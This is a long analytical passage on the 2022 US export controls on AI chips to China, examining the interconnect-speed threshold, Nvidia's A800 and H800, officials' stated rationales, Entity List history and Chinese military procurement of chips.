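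Biren reportedly responded by lowering the BR100's advertised rate from 640 to 576 gigabytes per second. The new figure is the combined rate of seven of the chip's eight accelerator links and its PCIe connection. This suggests Biren believed the PCIe connection counted toward the threshold, because the links between accelerators were below it on their own.

Intel appears to have read the rule the same way. Rhodium Group lists Intel's Gaudi2 among the chips that makers cut down for the Chinese market. The standard Gaudi2 has 24 network ports of 100 gigabits per second, for a total of 600 gigabytes per second counting both directions, and the Chinese version reportedly had 21. Twenty-one ports and a PCIe connection come to 589 gigabytes per second, just under the rule's threshold of 600, while 22 ports would have brought the total to 614.

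These two designs show that the phrase had practical effects, and that a manufacturer could keep a chip out of the entry by giving up a small part of its links. They don't prove that BIS meant to count PCIe. The companies may have chosen the cautious reading because the penalties for a mistake were severe.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia's A800 had the same compute as the A100, but its NVLink bandwidth was cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. An Nvidia spokesperson said in Data Center Knowledge's *Nvidia Skirts U.S. Export Controls to China with Alternative Chip* that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and had gone into production in the third quarter.

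The H800 followed in 2023 as a version of the H100 with NVLink cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia also removed nearly all of its 64-bit performance, which matters for simulations, but kept the fast 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that AI uses. Both the A800 and the H800 still met the compute threshold. In October 2023, BIS removed the transfer test and the government applied the new controls to Nvidia early. Nvidia then named both chips among its data-centre products with a score of 4800 or more, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported.

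Nvidia could choose which test to fail. For the A100, failing either one would have sacrificed little performance. Cutting its arithmetic speed by 4 percent would have put it just below the compute threshold of 4800 without any change to its links. For the H100, failing the compute test would have required giving up about 70 percent of its arithmetic speed. Slowing the links instead preserved all of its 8-bit and 16-bit speed, although it could still make the chip slower at work shared among many chips.

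That difference would grow with each new generation of accelerators as long as BIS left the thresholds unchanged. Each generation would have had to give up a larger share of its computing power to fall below the compute threshold, while limiting its links to 400 gigabytes per second would always have kept it below the interconnect threshold. The August letter had given Nvidia early notice of the joint test. In the filing that disclosed the test, Nvidia said it was trying to meet Chinese customers' needs with products that the requirement did not cover.

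## What officials said the two tests were for

Thea Kendler, the head of export administration at BIS, held a public briefing six days after the agency released the rule. She said the chip restrictions applied "only" to chips that exceed very high performance thresholds and "are also capable of very rapidly sending information to other chips". This statement comes closer to explaining the interconnect test than any other that officials made that autumn. It describes the parameter in plain English without giving a reason why fast communication between chips should matter to national security.

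Kendler presented the two thresholds as limits on the rule, which BIS meant to cover just "the most advanced chips and supercomputers that exist today". Kendler said BIS had scoped its measures narrowly so that they would have "the least possible impact on commercial activity" and would not disrupt supply chains. This remark was about the whole package, including the controls on chip-making equipment, and not about the interconnect test in particular. But it fits that test well, because the test could only shorten the list of covered chips.

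Kendler also connected AI with large machines, describing AI capabilities as "facilitated by supercomputing, built on advanced semiconductors". That view gives a reason to care how well chips work together, but Kendler did not mention it when introducing the chip test. When someone asked which parameters of AI BIS had considered, Kendler replied that the controls rested on the technical parameters of the chip and were "not tied to a definition of Artificial Intelligence". An engineering case for 600 gigabytes per second would have to start from some particular AI work, such as training a model of a certain size on a certain number of chips, and BIS did not specify any.

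The briefing is also unreliable on the engineering. Kendler equated the rule's 100-petaflop computers with "exascale supercomputers", but an exascale machine is ten times as fast.

### A large lead and a narrow rule

Kendler described the purpose of the new measures by repeating, almost word for word, a White House statement that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, made that statement at a technology summit on 16 September. He said the United States used to follow a "sliding scale", under which it tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors.

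Sullivan's speech contains no thresholds. The aim of keeping as large a lead as possible is, if anything, a reason to leave out the interconnect test, because a compute threshold alone would have kept more chips from China. Either officials thought that fast chips with slow links would do little to reduce the American lead, or they had some other reason to leave those chips on sale.

A week before the rule, Tarun Chhabra, a senior technology official at the White House's National Security Council, spoke at *Global China* (2022), an online event run by Brookings, a Washington think tank. He said it made no sense to restrict a technology that China could replicate overnight, or one that a firm in another country would simply supply instead. He also said companies often asked the government for clear red lines, so that they would know what they could sell. These remarks help to explain why officials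 would choose a published numerical threshold for the best US-designed chips. They don't explain the interconnect threshold, because a Chinese company would also have found a gaming card as powerful as the RTX 4090 very hard to replicate, so Chhabra's criteria would not have exempted it.

Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran BIS, took questions at another Washington think tank, CNAS, on 27 October (*A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022). He described the chip controls as restrictions on the highest-end chips for AI and supercomputers, and did not mention the links between chips. He said BIS acted "purely" for national security and did not balance security against trade. A questioner from the Carnegie Endowment asked whether BIS had weighed the harm to China's civilian economy. Estevez replied that national security would override that consideration,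 but added that BIS had aimed the rule at only a "subset" of the semiconductor business. China could still make chips for car airbags, for example.

Kendler emphasized limiting commercial harm, which seems to conflict with Estevez's claim that BIS did not balance security against trade. The two statements are compatible if BIS refused to give up security for sales but saw no point in restricting chips it considered harmless. Estevez gave some support to this view in a June 2026 interview with The Wire China, an online magazine, when he listed the questions BIS considered before any major control. They included whether the control would achieve its aim, whether BIS could enforce it and how it would affect industry. Estevez said the aim in this case was to slow China's development of AI for military use.

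At the CNAS event, Paul Scharre, a researcher there, asked whether the chip threshold would rise over time, since cutting-edge chips eventually become old ones. Estevez answered that BIS had set a floor and expected to keep it. That fits Sullivan's rejection of the sliding scale. But if a compute threshold stays fixed while chips get faster, it will cover more ordinary products. The RTX 4090, which had gone on sale two weeks before the event, already exceeded the threshold.

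Under the joint test, a consumer card with no fast links would stay outside the rule no matter how powerful it became. The interconnect threshold therefore made it easier for BIS to keep the compute threshold fixed for years. Estevez did not make this argument and may not have had it in mind.

### Where the policy came from

The plan to restrict AI chips predated the rule. For a history published in 2025, The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials from the Biden administration and both Trump administrations, many of them anonymously. The history traces the policy to two groups outside the executive branch. One was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study AI and national security. In 2021 the commission recommended export controls on China as part of a report of about 750 pages. At the October briefing,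 Kendler quoted the report's description of AI as "the quintessential 'dual-use' technology", meaning one with both civilian and military uses.

The other was CSET, the Georgetown research centre that Jason Matheny then led. Its scholars, including Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan, wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to do more to control the flow of chips and chip-making equipment to China. By 2021 all four had joined the Biden administration, along with Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission. They worked at the National Security Council and the White House science office. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the controls.

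People who had studied AI chips for years could therefore have influenced the choice of tests. But the magazine's history covers the decision to restrict chips at all and does not identify who proposed measuring the links between them. It also suggests that AI chips were not the original focus. The group's first instructions, during the presidential transition, were to work on controls for chip-making equipment, and the plan was later extended to chips. Chip-making equipment was also Chhabra's main example at Brookings of a technology that is hard to replicate.

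According to The Wire China, President Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. BIS officials told GAO they started work on the rule that spring, so the White House had probably settled the policy before BIS began drafting. By then Nvidia was preparing to produce the H100 in volume, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could acquire it. The H100 was well above both thresholds, so officials mainly concerned with that chip could add an interconnect test and the rule would still cover the standard version.

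Former officials also recalled Biden telling the team to "use a scalpel", "be surgical", and keep the controls narrow and tailored. Sullivan called this approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a small number of technologies. But Biden also told the team to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China more generally. The chip entry is consistent with both instructions, since it covered very few chips but nearly banned the sale of those it did. Like Kendler's remark about narrow scope, these recollections are weak evidence about the interconnect test because they concern the controls as a whole. The officials also gave them about three years later.

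Dean Ball, a lead writer of the second Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the magazine that the military AI rationale for the controls was "a nice lie" and that they were really aimed at economic competition. He was talking about the policy in general, including later disputes over weaker chips. The pairing of the two tests is slight evidence against this view of the 2022 rule, because officials who mainly wanted to hold back China's economy would have had little reason to add a condition that left some very powerful chips on sale there, unless they were also trying to protect Nvidia's revenue.

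### Clusters or gaming cards

Officials did not explain the interconnect test, so outside analysts had to infer its purpose. They suggested that BIS used fast links to identify chips built for clusters, or that it wanted to spare gaming cards and other products that work in a single machine. Both readings appear in Gregory Allen's CSIS article *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, written within days of the rule. According to Allen, the White House was trying to limit the controls to chips designed for networking in the data centres and supercomputing facilities that train and run large AI models. He wrote that China would still be able to buy highly parallel chips for individual computers, such as those in video game consoles.

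Allen had recently worked on AI strategy at the Pentagon, so the account deserves some weight, but Allen gave no source for the White House's intention. Allen often attributed information to "government sources" in later work, so the lack of any attribution here suggests that Allen made an informed inference from the rule itself.

The article also gives a reason the choice of chip parameters mattered so much. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. The university obtained the chips through shell companies and kept using them to build leading supercomputers. Allen argued that by 2022 the government had stopped trying to distinguish military buyers from civilian ones. If so, the rule could protect harmless trade only by distinguishing between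 types of chip, and a compute threshold alone could not distinguish an A100 from a powerful gaming card.

Under the two readings, BIS arrived at the same rule in different ways. If it was looking for cluster chips, it started with the machines it was worried about and looked for what their chips had in common. If it was protecting gaming cards, it probably started with a compute threshold, noticed that some consumer products would soon exceed it, and added a condition that those products would not meet. Either way, the entry covers the A100 but not the RTX 4090, so it is impossible to tell from the list of covered chips which concern came first. Officials could also have had both in mind.

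Reasonable indirect evidence supports the idea that BIS was sparing ordinary products. Kendler and Biden both wanted a narrow rule. Allen wrote for CSIS in December 2024 that one rationale for the 2022 controls was to limit US industry's losses by letting it keep selling less advanced technology to China. Of the ten chips compared earlier, the interconnect test exempted only one, a gaming card.

But neither Sullivan's speech nor Estevez's October remarks mention gaming. Allen's example of a game console doesn't help much either, because the compute test alone would have exempted it. Sony advertises about 10.3 teraflops at 32 bits for the PlayStation 5, which gives a score of about 330, far below the compute threshold. The interconnect test made a difference only for much more powerful cards.

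The case that the interconnect test was aimed at clusters is a little stronger, because it follows from what the test measures. Kendler explained the test in plain English as being about sending information "to other chips", and the same briefing linked AI with supercomputing. Estevez went further in January 2025 in a public conversation with Allen at CSIS, *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*. He said all the semiconductor controls since 2022 had been about impeding China's ability to build large language models that could threaten the United States and its allies. Companies train such models on clusters, so that aim would be a good reason to consider the links between chips.

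This explanation may also be hindsight. Estevez pointed out in the same conversation that the October 2022 rule came before ChatGPT made language models famous. At CNAS in 2022, he had talked instead about sensors, missile seekers, radar, autonomous vehicles and AI surveillance. A chip inside a missile does not need to exchange 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, although its software could have been developed on a cluster.

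CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the Biden administration's controls, states the cluster reading more generally. It says the 2022 rule was based on an assumption that AI capability depends on the power of each chip and the ability to network large numbers of them, or "performance = quality × quantity". On this view, the compute threshold addresses quality, and the interconnect threshold addresses quantity because fast links let a buyer make good use of more chips.

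The formula helps explain why somemight care about both properties, but it doesn't lead to the test BIS wrote. If capability is a product, a chip can make up for slower links with more computing power. Multiplying compute score by link speed, as a crude stand-in for the formula, gives about 3 million for the A100 and about 6.3 million for the H800. By this measure the H800 is about twice as capable, yet the rule covered the A100 but not the H800. A limit on the product, or a second, higher compute threshold with no interconnect condition, would have matched the formula more closely.

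The guide does not attribute the formula to any official, and it gets some technical details wrong, such as giving the H800's link speed as 300 gigabytes per second instead of 400. It argues that BIS overestimated the importance of interconnect speed and underestimated what a buyer could do with large numbers of weaker chips. The second criticism is hard to dispute, since Google had trained PaLM on chips below the compute threshold.

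CSET's explainer on the October 2023 revision is consistent with both readings. CSET wrote that the new system covered many more chips, including high-performing gaming chips, and "not just those chips needed to train frontier AI models". This implies that the 2022 tests came closer to isolating training chips. But CSET was also inferring the officials' reasons, and qualified its account with "may" and "likely".

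Neither purpose required a threshold as high as 600 gigabytes per second, the A100's advertised link speed. If BIS had set the threshold at 200, the entry would still have excluded a gaming card with 64 gigabytes per second, but it would have covered the A800 and H800, which had 400. Nvidia could have cut their links further, but its customers would have noticed the difference more. A lower threshold would also have identified cluster chips better, since OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on V100s, whose links ran at 300 gigabytes per second.

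### What officials expected the rule to do

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025, cites government sources who said officials knew the two thresholds would stop sales of the A100 and H100. The officials expected Chinese customers to have to fall back on the V100, which dated from 2017. They also considered that Nvidia might design a chip for China that exceeded only one threshold, but assumed this would take several years, as a new AI chip normally does. Allen (2025) gave a House committee the same account the following month in the written testimony *DeepSeek*.

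If the sources are right, officials saw that a chip could avoid the rule by staying below either threshold, but thought they had years to deal with it. They had overlooked that chip makers commonly build in spare circuits and tiny electrical fuses so that they can switch off a defective part and still sell the chip. Nvidia used the fuses on finished A100s to slow their links to other chips without reducing their computing speed, and sold the result as the A800. The H800 needed only minor redesign.

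This account explains why officials were willing to accept a joint test, but not what they hoped to gain from it. The expected fallback to the V100 suggests that they did not foresee the interconnect condition exempting any data-centre accelerator soon. On that assumption, gaming and other single-machine products were the main ones that could benefit, which gives some further support to the idea that BIS was sparing them.

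But the sources were anonymous and had an interest in presenting the A800 as a technical surprise. Their forecast was also too simple, because Chinese customers would have had a better option than the V100 even without the A800. Nvidia's A30 was already on sale, had a higher compute score than the V100 and fell below both thresholds.

Former officials told CSIS that by December 2022 the government knew internally that A800 and H800 sales were defeating the policy. The government did not change the thresholds until October 2023. Nvidia reported more than $9 billion of sales to China in the intervening year, including chips for other purposes.

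Officials disagreed about whether a chip with slower links was a problem. One person told The Wire China that, in the debate over the 2023 revision, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. The White House and the other three agencies involved rejected the idea. If Commerce, which contains BIS, was still willing to allow such a chip in 2023, the agencies may never have agreed on what the interconnect threshold was for.

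In the January 2025 conversation at CSIS, Estevez conceded, "We didn't get the parameter exactly right." He agreed when Allen suggested that this referred to the move away from combining processor speed with interconnect speed. Estevez said he had never made a semiconductor, and that probably almost no one on the BIS team had either. The department's new office for chip subsidies then brought in people with that experience, and Estevez spent a lot of time asking AI developers and chip companies what makes a good AI chip.

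Estevez said at CNAS that BIS had discussed the chip controls in detail with companies before the rule. But the later account suggests that BIS learned much of what it needed to know about AI chips only after it had published the thresholds.

Kendler was more guarded when The Wire China asked about the controls in 2025. Kendler said that deciding what to control is a "fraught process" and that "we did the best we could with the information we had". That information kept changing, so BIS had to keep updating the rules. Neither Kendler nor Estevez has said publicly what information led BIS to measure the links between chips, who proposed the test, or why the threshold was 600.

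## Which Chinese military, weapons and surveillance uses the rule named

In the preamble to the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security set out what worried it about advanced chips and supercomputers in China. It wrote that China was already using them for:

- faster and more accurate military decisions, planning and logistics;
- autonomous military systems, such as those for radar, jamming, signals intelligence (intercepting an enemy's transmissions) and "cognitive electronic warfare", in which software learns to recognise and counter unfamiliar radio and radar signals;
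- the design and testing of weapons, including nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons (which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound) and other advanced missiles, and the analysis of battlefield effects;
- AI surveillance that tracks citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

BIS stated all of this as current fact, but it gave no example of a particular jammer, missile or camera network that depended on the kind of chip it was restricting. The cases it cited elsewhere in the preamble concern organisations it had already blacklisted, mostly for their work on supercomputers.

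### From the Tianhe machines to the 28 organisations

The blacklist, called the Entity List, names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive goods under US export law. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury departments can add an organisation by majority vote. The committee needs reasonable cause to believe that the organisation is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It publishes short reasons for its decisions, but not the evidence behind them.

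In February 2015 the committee added the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) to the Entity List, along with the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The centres housed two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, that NUDT had built with US processors and circuit boards. Tianhe-2 was then the fastest computer in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) stated that the machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities".

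China has not announced a nuclear test explosion since 1996, so its weapons designers must study warheads largely by simulation. This makes the claim plausible, although BIS did not describe any of the calculations. BIS also left room for sales to the four organisations by promising to review licence applications case by case.

The committee added five more organisations in June 2019. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) named three leaders of China's effort to build exascale computers, which reach a thousand petaflops: NUDT, the computer maker Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. Sugon had publicly acknowledged that its machines had military users, and a research institute of the Chinese military's General Staff owned the Wuxi institute. The other three organisations added were companies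 in which Sugon held a direct or indirect stake, and the committee listed them because of the risk they posed rather than anything they had done.

The 2019 notice also shows how easily a listed buyer could get around the list. Since 2015 NUDT had bought goods under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, using four addresses that were not in its entry. *Guofang keji* is Chinese for "defence technology", but an exporter who searched the list for the full name would have found nothing. BIS added the name and the addresses to NUDT's entry, which by then carried a presumption of denial.

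In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) listed seven more: the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and three chip developers, including Tianjin Phytium. BIS gave the same reason for all seven, that they supported China's military, its "destabilizing" modernisation or its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. In the 2022 preamble BIS singled out Phytium. It added that computing facilities of the type found at these organisations help to design stealth technology, space planes, hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons, without linking any particular weapon to a particular machine.

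These 16 organisations and 12 others make up the 28 on which BIS tightened the restrictions in October 2022.

| Organisations | Number | First listed |
|---|---|---|
| NUDT and three national supercomputing centres | 4 | 2015 |
| Sugon, three related companies and the Wuxi Jiangnan institute | 5 | 2019 |
| Four more national supercomputing centres, Phytium and two other chip developers | 7 | 2021 |
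| SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, iFlytek, Dahua and Intellifusion (AI and surveillance companies) | 6 | 2019–2020 |
| Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology and Northwestern Polytechnical University | 3 | 2001–2020 |
| Changsha Jingjia, New H3C Semiconductor and an aerospace chip institute | 3 | 2021–2022 |

At CNAS, Estevez described all 28 as firms developing supercomputers. This is wrong for several of them. Dahua makes surveillance cameras, and iFlytek is best known for speech recognition.

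The six AI and surveillance companies are the main evidence behind the preamble's claim about surveillance. The committee listed five of them in October 2019, together with the public security bureau of the Xinjiang region and 18 of its local branches. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2023 that it had acted because of mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. The public record therefore links AI companies to abuse, but it covers what their products did, not which chips the companies had used to develop them.

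All 28 already needed a licence for anything subject to US export law. In 2022 BIS widened that category to cover more goods made abroad with US technology, because many supercomputer parts are made that way. BIS considered these buyers dangerous, so the new restriction on them has no threshold for computing power or link speed. An importer in China could buy an RTX 4090 gaming card for most customers without a licence, but not for Sugon. The paired thresholds in 3A090 mattered for the rest of China, where BIS could not say in advance which buyers were dangerous.

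### Why a list of military buyers was not enough

Military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing the barriers between civilian industry and the defence sector, weakens a blacklist in two ways. The military can buy chips through civilian companies that aren't on the blacklist. It can also buy a product, such as a trained AI model, from a civilian company that bought its chips legally. The second route is harder to block, because the chips never leave the company that ordered them and the company's statement about who will use them is true.

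*Silicon Twist*, a June 2022 report from Georgetown's CSET, gave the best public evidence of the first route available before the rule. It examined 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020, and found 24 public contracts for 97 AI chips. Nearly all the chips came from four American designers: Nvidia, Intel, Microsemi and Xilinx (now part of AMD). The report found no public orders for high-end AI chips designed by Chinese companies.

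None of the seven suppliers that CSET identified was on a US list of restricted buyers, and probably none of the 97 chips had needed an export licence. CSET compared pursuing individual suppliers to "whack-a-mole", since the military could always find another supplier. It also found that the military often bought ready-made AI systems from universities and private companies, which bought US-designed chips.

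The sample was small and incomplete. Wccftech's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel’s Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army* notes that the records ran only from March to December 2020, that the military awarded close to 2,000 classified contracts during that period, and that CSET could not confirm that the chips arrived. The study is good evidence that the military wanted US chips and knew how to order them, but it does not reliably show how many it had.

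CSET concluded that controls on particular buyers were probably not enough, and suggested controls based on chips' physical and technical characteristics. It advised against banning all chip exports to China, which it thought would alienate US partners in the region and endanger the US chip industry. The October rule follows this advice fairly closely. BIS had begun work on the rule before CSET's study came out, but several former CSET scholars were in the administration, so the resemblance is not surprising.

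Officials had reasons to stop trying to separate military buyers from civilian ones. One was that NUDT had bought Intel processors through shell companies. The Entity List could also be out of date. Allen wrote for CSIS that the Chinese chip designer Cambricon was still not on it in October 2022, although it sold to blacklisted companies that supplied supercomputers to the military. At CNAS, Estevez acknowledged that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had one export control officer in Beijing, though he stressed that the officer could draw on the rest of the US government and its allies. In 2023, BIS told commenters that military-civil fusion had made it "much more challenging" to identify purely civilian transactions.

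This reasoning explains why BIS restricted chips for all of China, but not why it included the interconnect test. If anything, the reasoning counts against that test. If officials could not tell military buyers from civilian ones, they also could not be sure that gaming cards would go to gamers.

The United States has blacklisted China's main nuclear weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, since 1997. But the laboratory's own research papers describe computers with Intel Xeon processors and Nvidia GeForce RTX cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nuclear Lab Uses Intel, Nvidia Chips Despite Ban*, a finding that comes from a January 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation. GeForce is Nvidia's consumer brand, and all of its cards fall far below the rule's interconnect threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Nuclear Weapons Research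 Institute Procures US Semiconductors Despite Export Controls* adds that the laboratory bought through resellers in China and used many of the chips for research on fluid dynamics, which many sciences rely on, including the modelling of nuclear explosions.

So consumer hardware was useful to the laboratory that US officials had most reason to worry about. The cards could not have replaced a supercomputer, but a compute threshold alone would have done more than the joint test to keep the laboratory from getting the next generation of them.

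### What the military has asked for since

Procurement records from after the rule are much richer. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses, covers more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. (The PLA, or People's Liberation Army, is China's armed forces.) More than 540 of the records name an accelerator by model. The A100 appears in 177, more than any other chip, followed by the A800 with 70, the H100 with 58 and the H800 with 17.

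The A800 figure is directly relevant to the interconnect test because the A800 was the version of the A100 with slower links. Military buyers wanted it even though it was on legal sale for only about a year. They evidently thought the chip had some use, but they may have taken it because it was what was available, so their interest doesn't show that the slower links made no difference to them.

According to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), these records show that suppliers agreed to deliver chips, but not that the chips arrived. WireScreen's author, John Costello, told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that US technology was equipping the Chinese military. The records don't support a claim that strong, though it is unlikely that so many suppliers signed contracts and delivered nothing. Costello also found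 that the controls had slowed the buyers down. The Jiangnan institute, for example, failed to complete some of its tenders for US technology and had to readvertise them in another form.

Most of the orders with public details are small. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from the Washington research group C4ADS, counts at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $1.7 million in all. In March 2026 Beihang University, which has close ties to the military, announced that it had bought a workstation with four A100s, as Baptista reported for Reuters. By contrast, the largest contract that WireScreen documents, which NUDT awarded to the distributor Digital China, was worth about $55 million and covered a cluster of 474 servers.

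Nvidia has defended itself by pointing to the small numbers of chips involved. A company spokesman, John Rizzo, told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more, and that China had "more than enough domestic chips" for its military. The first point is a fair argument against the idea that the military is training leading AI models with the chips it bought. It is less persuasive about work that needs only a few servers, which includes some of the recorded work.

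In January 2024, for example, a military cyber unit in Beijing asked for four servers with A100s, a restricted chip, and specified that they must run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords. Hashcat tries enormous numbers of possible passwords, and each chip can work through its own share while barely communicating with the others, so the A100's fast links were nearly irrelevant to this plainly hostile purpose.

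Other requests look more like the uses in the preamble. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article by CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick, describes a military laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025. It wanted them to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with the help of large language models. Such modelling can show how an aircraft or ship appears to radar and heat sensors, which helps in both finding targets and hiding from an enemy. Another unit asked in July 2024 for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer (a core-hour is one processor core working for an hour) and required the supplier to offer V100s or A100s.

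The unit in the second case wanted to rent time on the machine. WireScreen found a similar contract, worth about $2.8 million, between the military's logistics force and the computing company Paratera. When the military rents, it sends its work to chips in a commercial data centre, so no customs officer or exporter sees a sale to a military buyer.

McFaul and Bresnick also found that military units have asked for systems built on finished civilian models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. Many such models were trained on US-designed chips. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, flight path analysis and comparing images. Others wanted DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles, support a training ground for cyberattacks, and work with systems for propaganda and "psychological attack".

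*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, and their range matches the rule's preamble fairly well. They included systems to help commanders choose targets, combine data from many sensors, detect US ships and submarines, and recognise people by their face or walk. One system would control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system, so they show that the military is experimenting widely but not which of these systems work.

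All this evidence dates from after the rule, so it can't show what officials knew in 2022 or why they chose their tests, though it can support BIS's judgment about what the Chinese military wanted. McFaul and Bresnick add that they can't estimate from public documents how much the military uses US chips, and that many of the same documents require Chinese technology.

### Which of these uses need fast links

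The uses in the preamble involve three kinds of computing. Simulation calculates how a physical system behaves, such as air flowing over a missile. Training adjusts the numbers inside an AI model, usually by running through a huge amount of data, until the model performs well. Running a model, or inference, means giving the trained model new data and using its answer.

| Kind of computing | Uses from the preamble | Do fast links between chips matter? |
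|---|---|---|
| Simulation on a supercomputer | Nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons and other missiles; battlefield effects | Usually a great deal |
| Training on a cluster | Models for decisions and planning, autonomous systems, signals intelligence and surveillance | A great deal for large models, little for small ones |
| Running a finished model | Jammers, radar, autonomous vehicles and cameras in service; software in command posts | Little for small models, more for very large ones |

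Of these uses, simulation has the longest record on the Entity List and the clearest tie to weapons of mass destruction. It splits a problem among thousands of processors, which repeatedly exchange results. But 3A090 is an odd way to single out chips for this work, because even the A100's 64-bit performance falls far short of the compute threshold.

The interconnect test also would not have covered the chips in Tianhe-2, the machine that started the Entity List record. Tianhe-2 contained about 48,000 Intel coprocessors, each connected to the rest of its server through an ordinary PCIe slot at a small fraction of 600 gigabytes per second. NUDT designed the network between the servers itself. With a peak of about 55 petaflops in 2015, the machine was also too slow to count as a supercomputer under the 2022 definition. Chips and computers had changed a great deal by 2022, but China had built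 the world's fastest computer from chips with slow links and could presumably do something similar again.

Training fits the joint test better. It relies on the low-precision arithmetic that the compute score favours, and training a large model requires many chips to keep exchanging results. Training also connects the chips to more of the uses in the preamble than any other kind of computing does, because a model trained on one cluster can later help a commander, steer a drone or pick a face out of a crowd. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made this connection in October 2023, when it wrote that AI models "trained on advanced computing ICs" could improve both the design and the use of advanced weapons and surveillance systems. BIS had not distinguished between training a model and running one in its 2022 list of uses.

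The later evidence from DeepSeek's military customers supports the same argument. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, published by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, also predicts that Chinese companies will rely on US computing "especially for AI training and high-performance applications", at least in the short term. If so, restricting the chips that civilian companies use for training also limits what the military can obtain from those companies.

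Of the uses the rule named, running finished models fits the paired thresholds worst. A face-recognition system for a city may analyse thousands of video streams, but each stream is a separate job, so the operator can add more chips without high-speed links between them. A jammer or a drone must react within a fraction of a second using whatever small processor it carries. China could do much of this work with chips that the rule left on sale, including gaming cards with a great deal of computing power.

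The largest language models are a partial exception. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The model must be compressed or spread over at least two chips, which exchange data for every word of the answer. Few people were thinking about military uses of such models in October 2022, so this need to exchange data is unlikely to have been the reason for the interconnect threshold.

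Estevez's remarks at CNAS about sensors and missile seekers don't fit well with all of this. A seeker is the part of a missile that finds and follows the target. Nobody would put an A100 in one, because the chip draws up to 400 watts and needs a server around it.

Estevez may have been thinking of chipmaking equipment, since he was defending the whole rule, which also restricted equipment for making advanced chips in China. Factories with that equipment could produce small, efficient processors for missiles and radars. He may also have meant the clusters on which engineers develop these systems. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s for infrared modelling shows a real connection between such computing and weapons development, though Estevez did not draw it.

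One commenter on the rule objected that Chinese military systems rely mainly on older and simpler chips made in China, which US controls would affect little. The commenter added that if the military came to need more advanced chips for AI, China could probably make them, though more slowly and at significant cost. BIS conceded that some Chinese weapons "may not rely on the most advanced ICs", but replied that advanced chips were critical for the most advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, and for the supercomputers that help design weapons.

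The reply is convincing about supercomputers, where BIS could point to a record going back to 2015. It is much weaker about the missiles themselves, because BIS gave no evidence that hypersonic missiles carry chips of the class it had restricted. Allen's CSIS article mentions studies that found Chinese military equipment "extremely reliant on U.S. chips", but those chips could be older and slower than the ones BIS restricted.

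BIS did not respond to the commenter's prediction that China would make its own chips, and that prediction has partly come true. The New York Times reported in June 2026 that Huawei was expected to produce millions of AI chips that year, and the Chinese military has asked for Huawei's chips by name. But WireScreen's records show that military units were still asking for Nvidia chips in 2025.

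## Why large-scale training and simulation depend on links between chips

Of the uses the rule named, the case for needing fast links between chips is strongest for training large AI models and simulating physical systems. Engineers had described the reasons in detail by 2021, and a reader can check the main argument with a few multiplications.

### Why one chip is not enough

OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The larger version of the A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes five of them just to hold the finished model.

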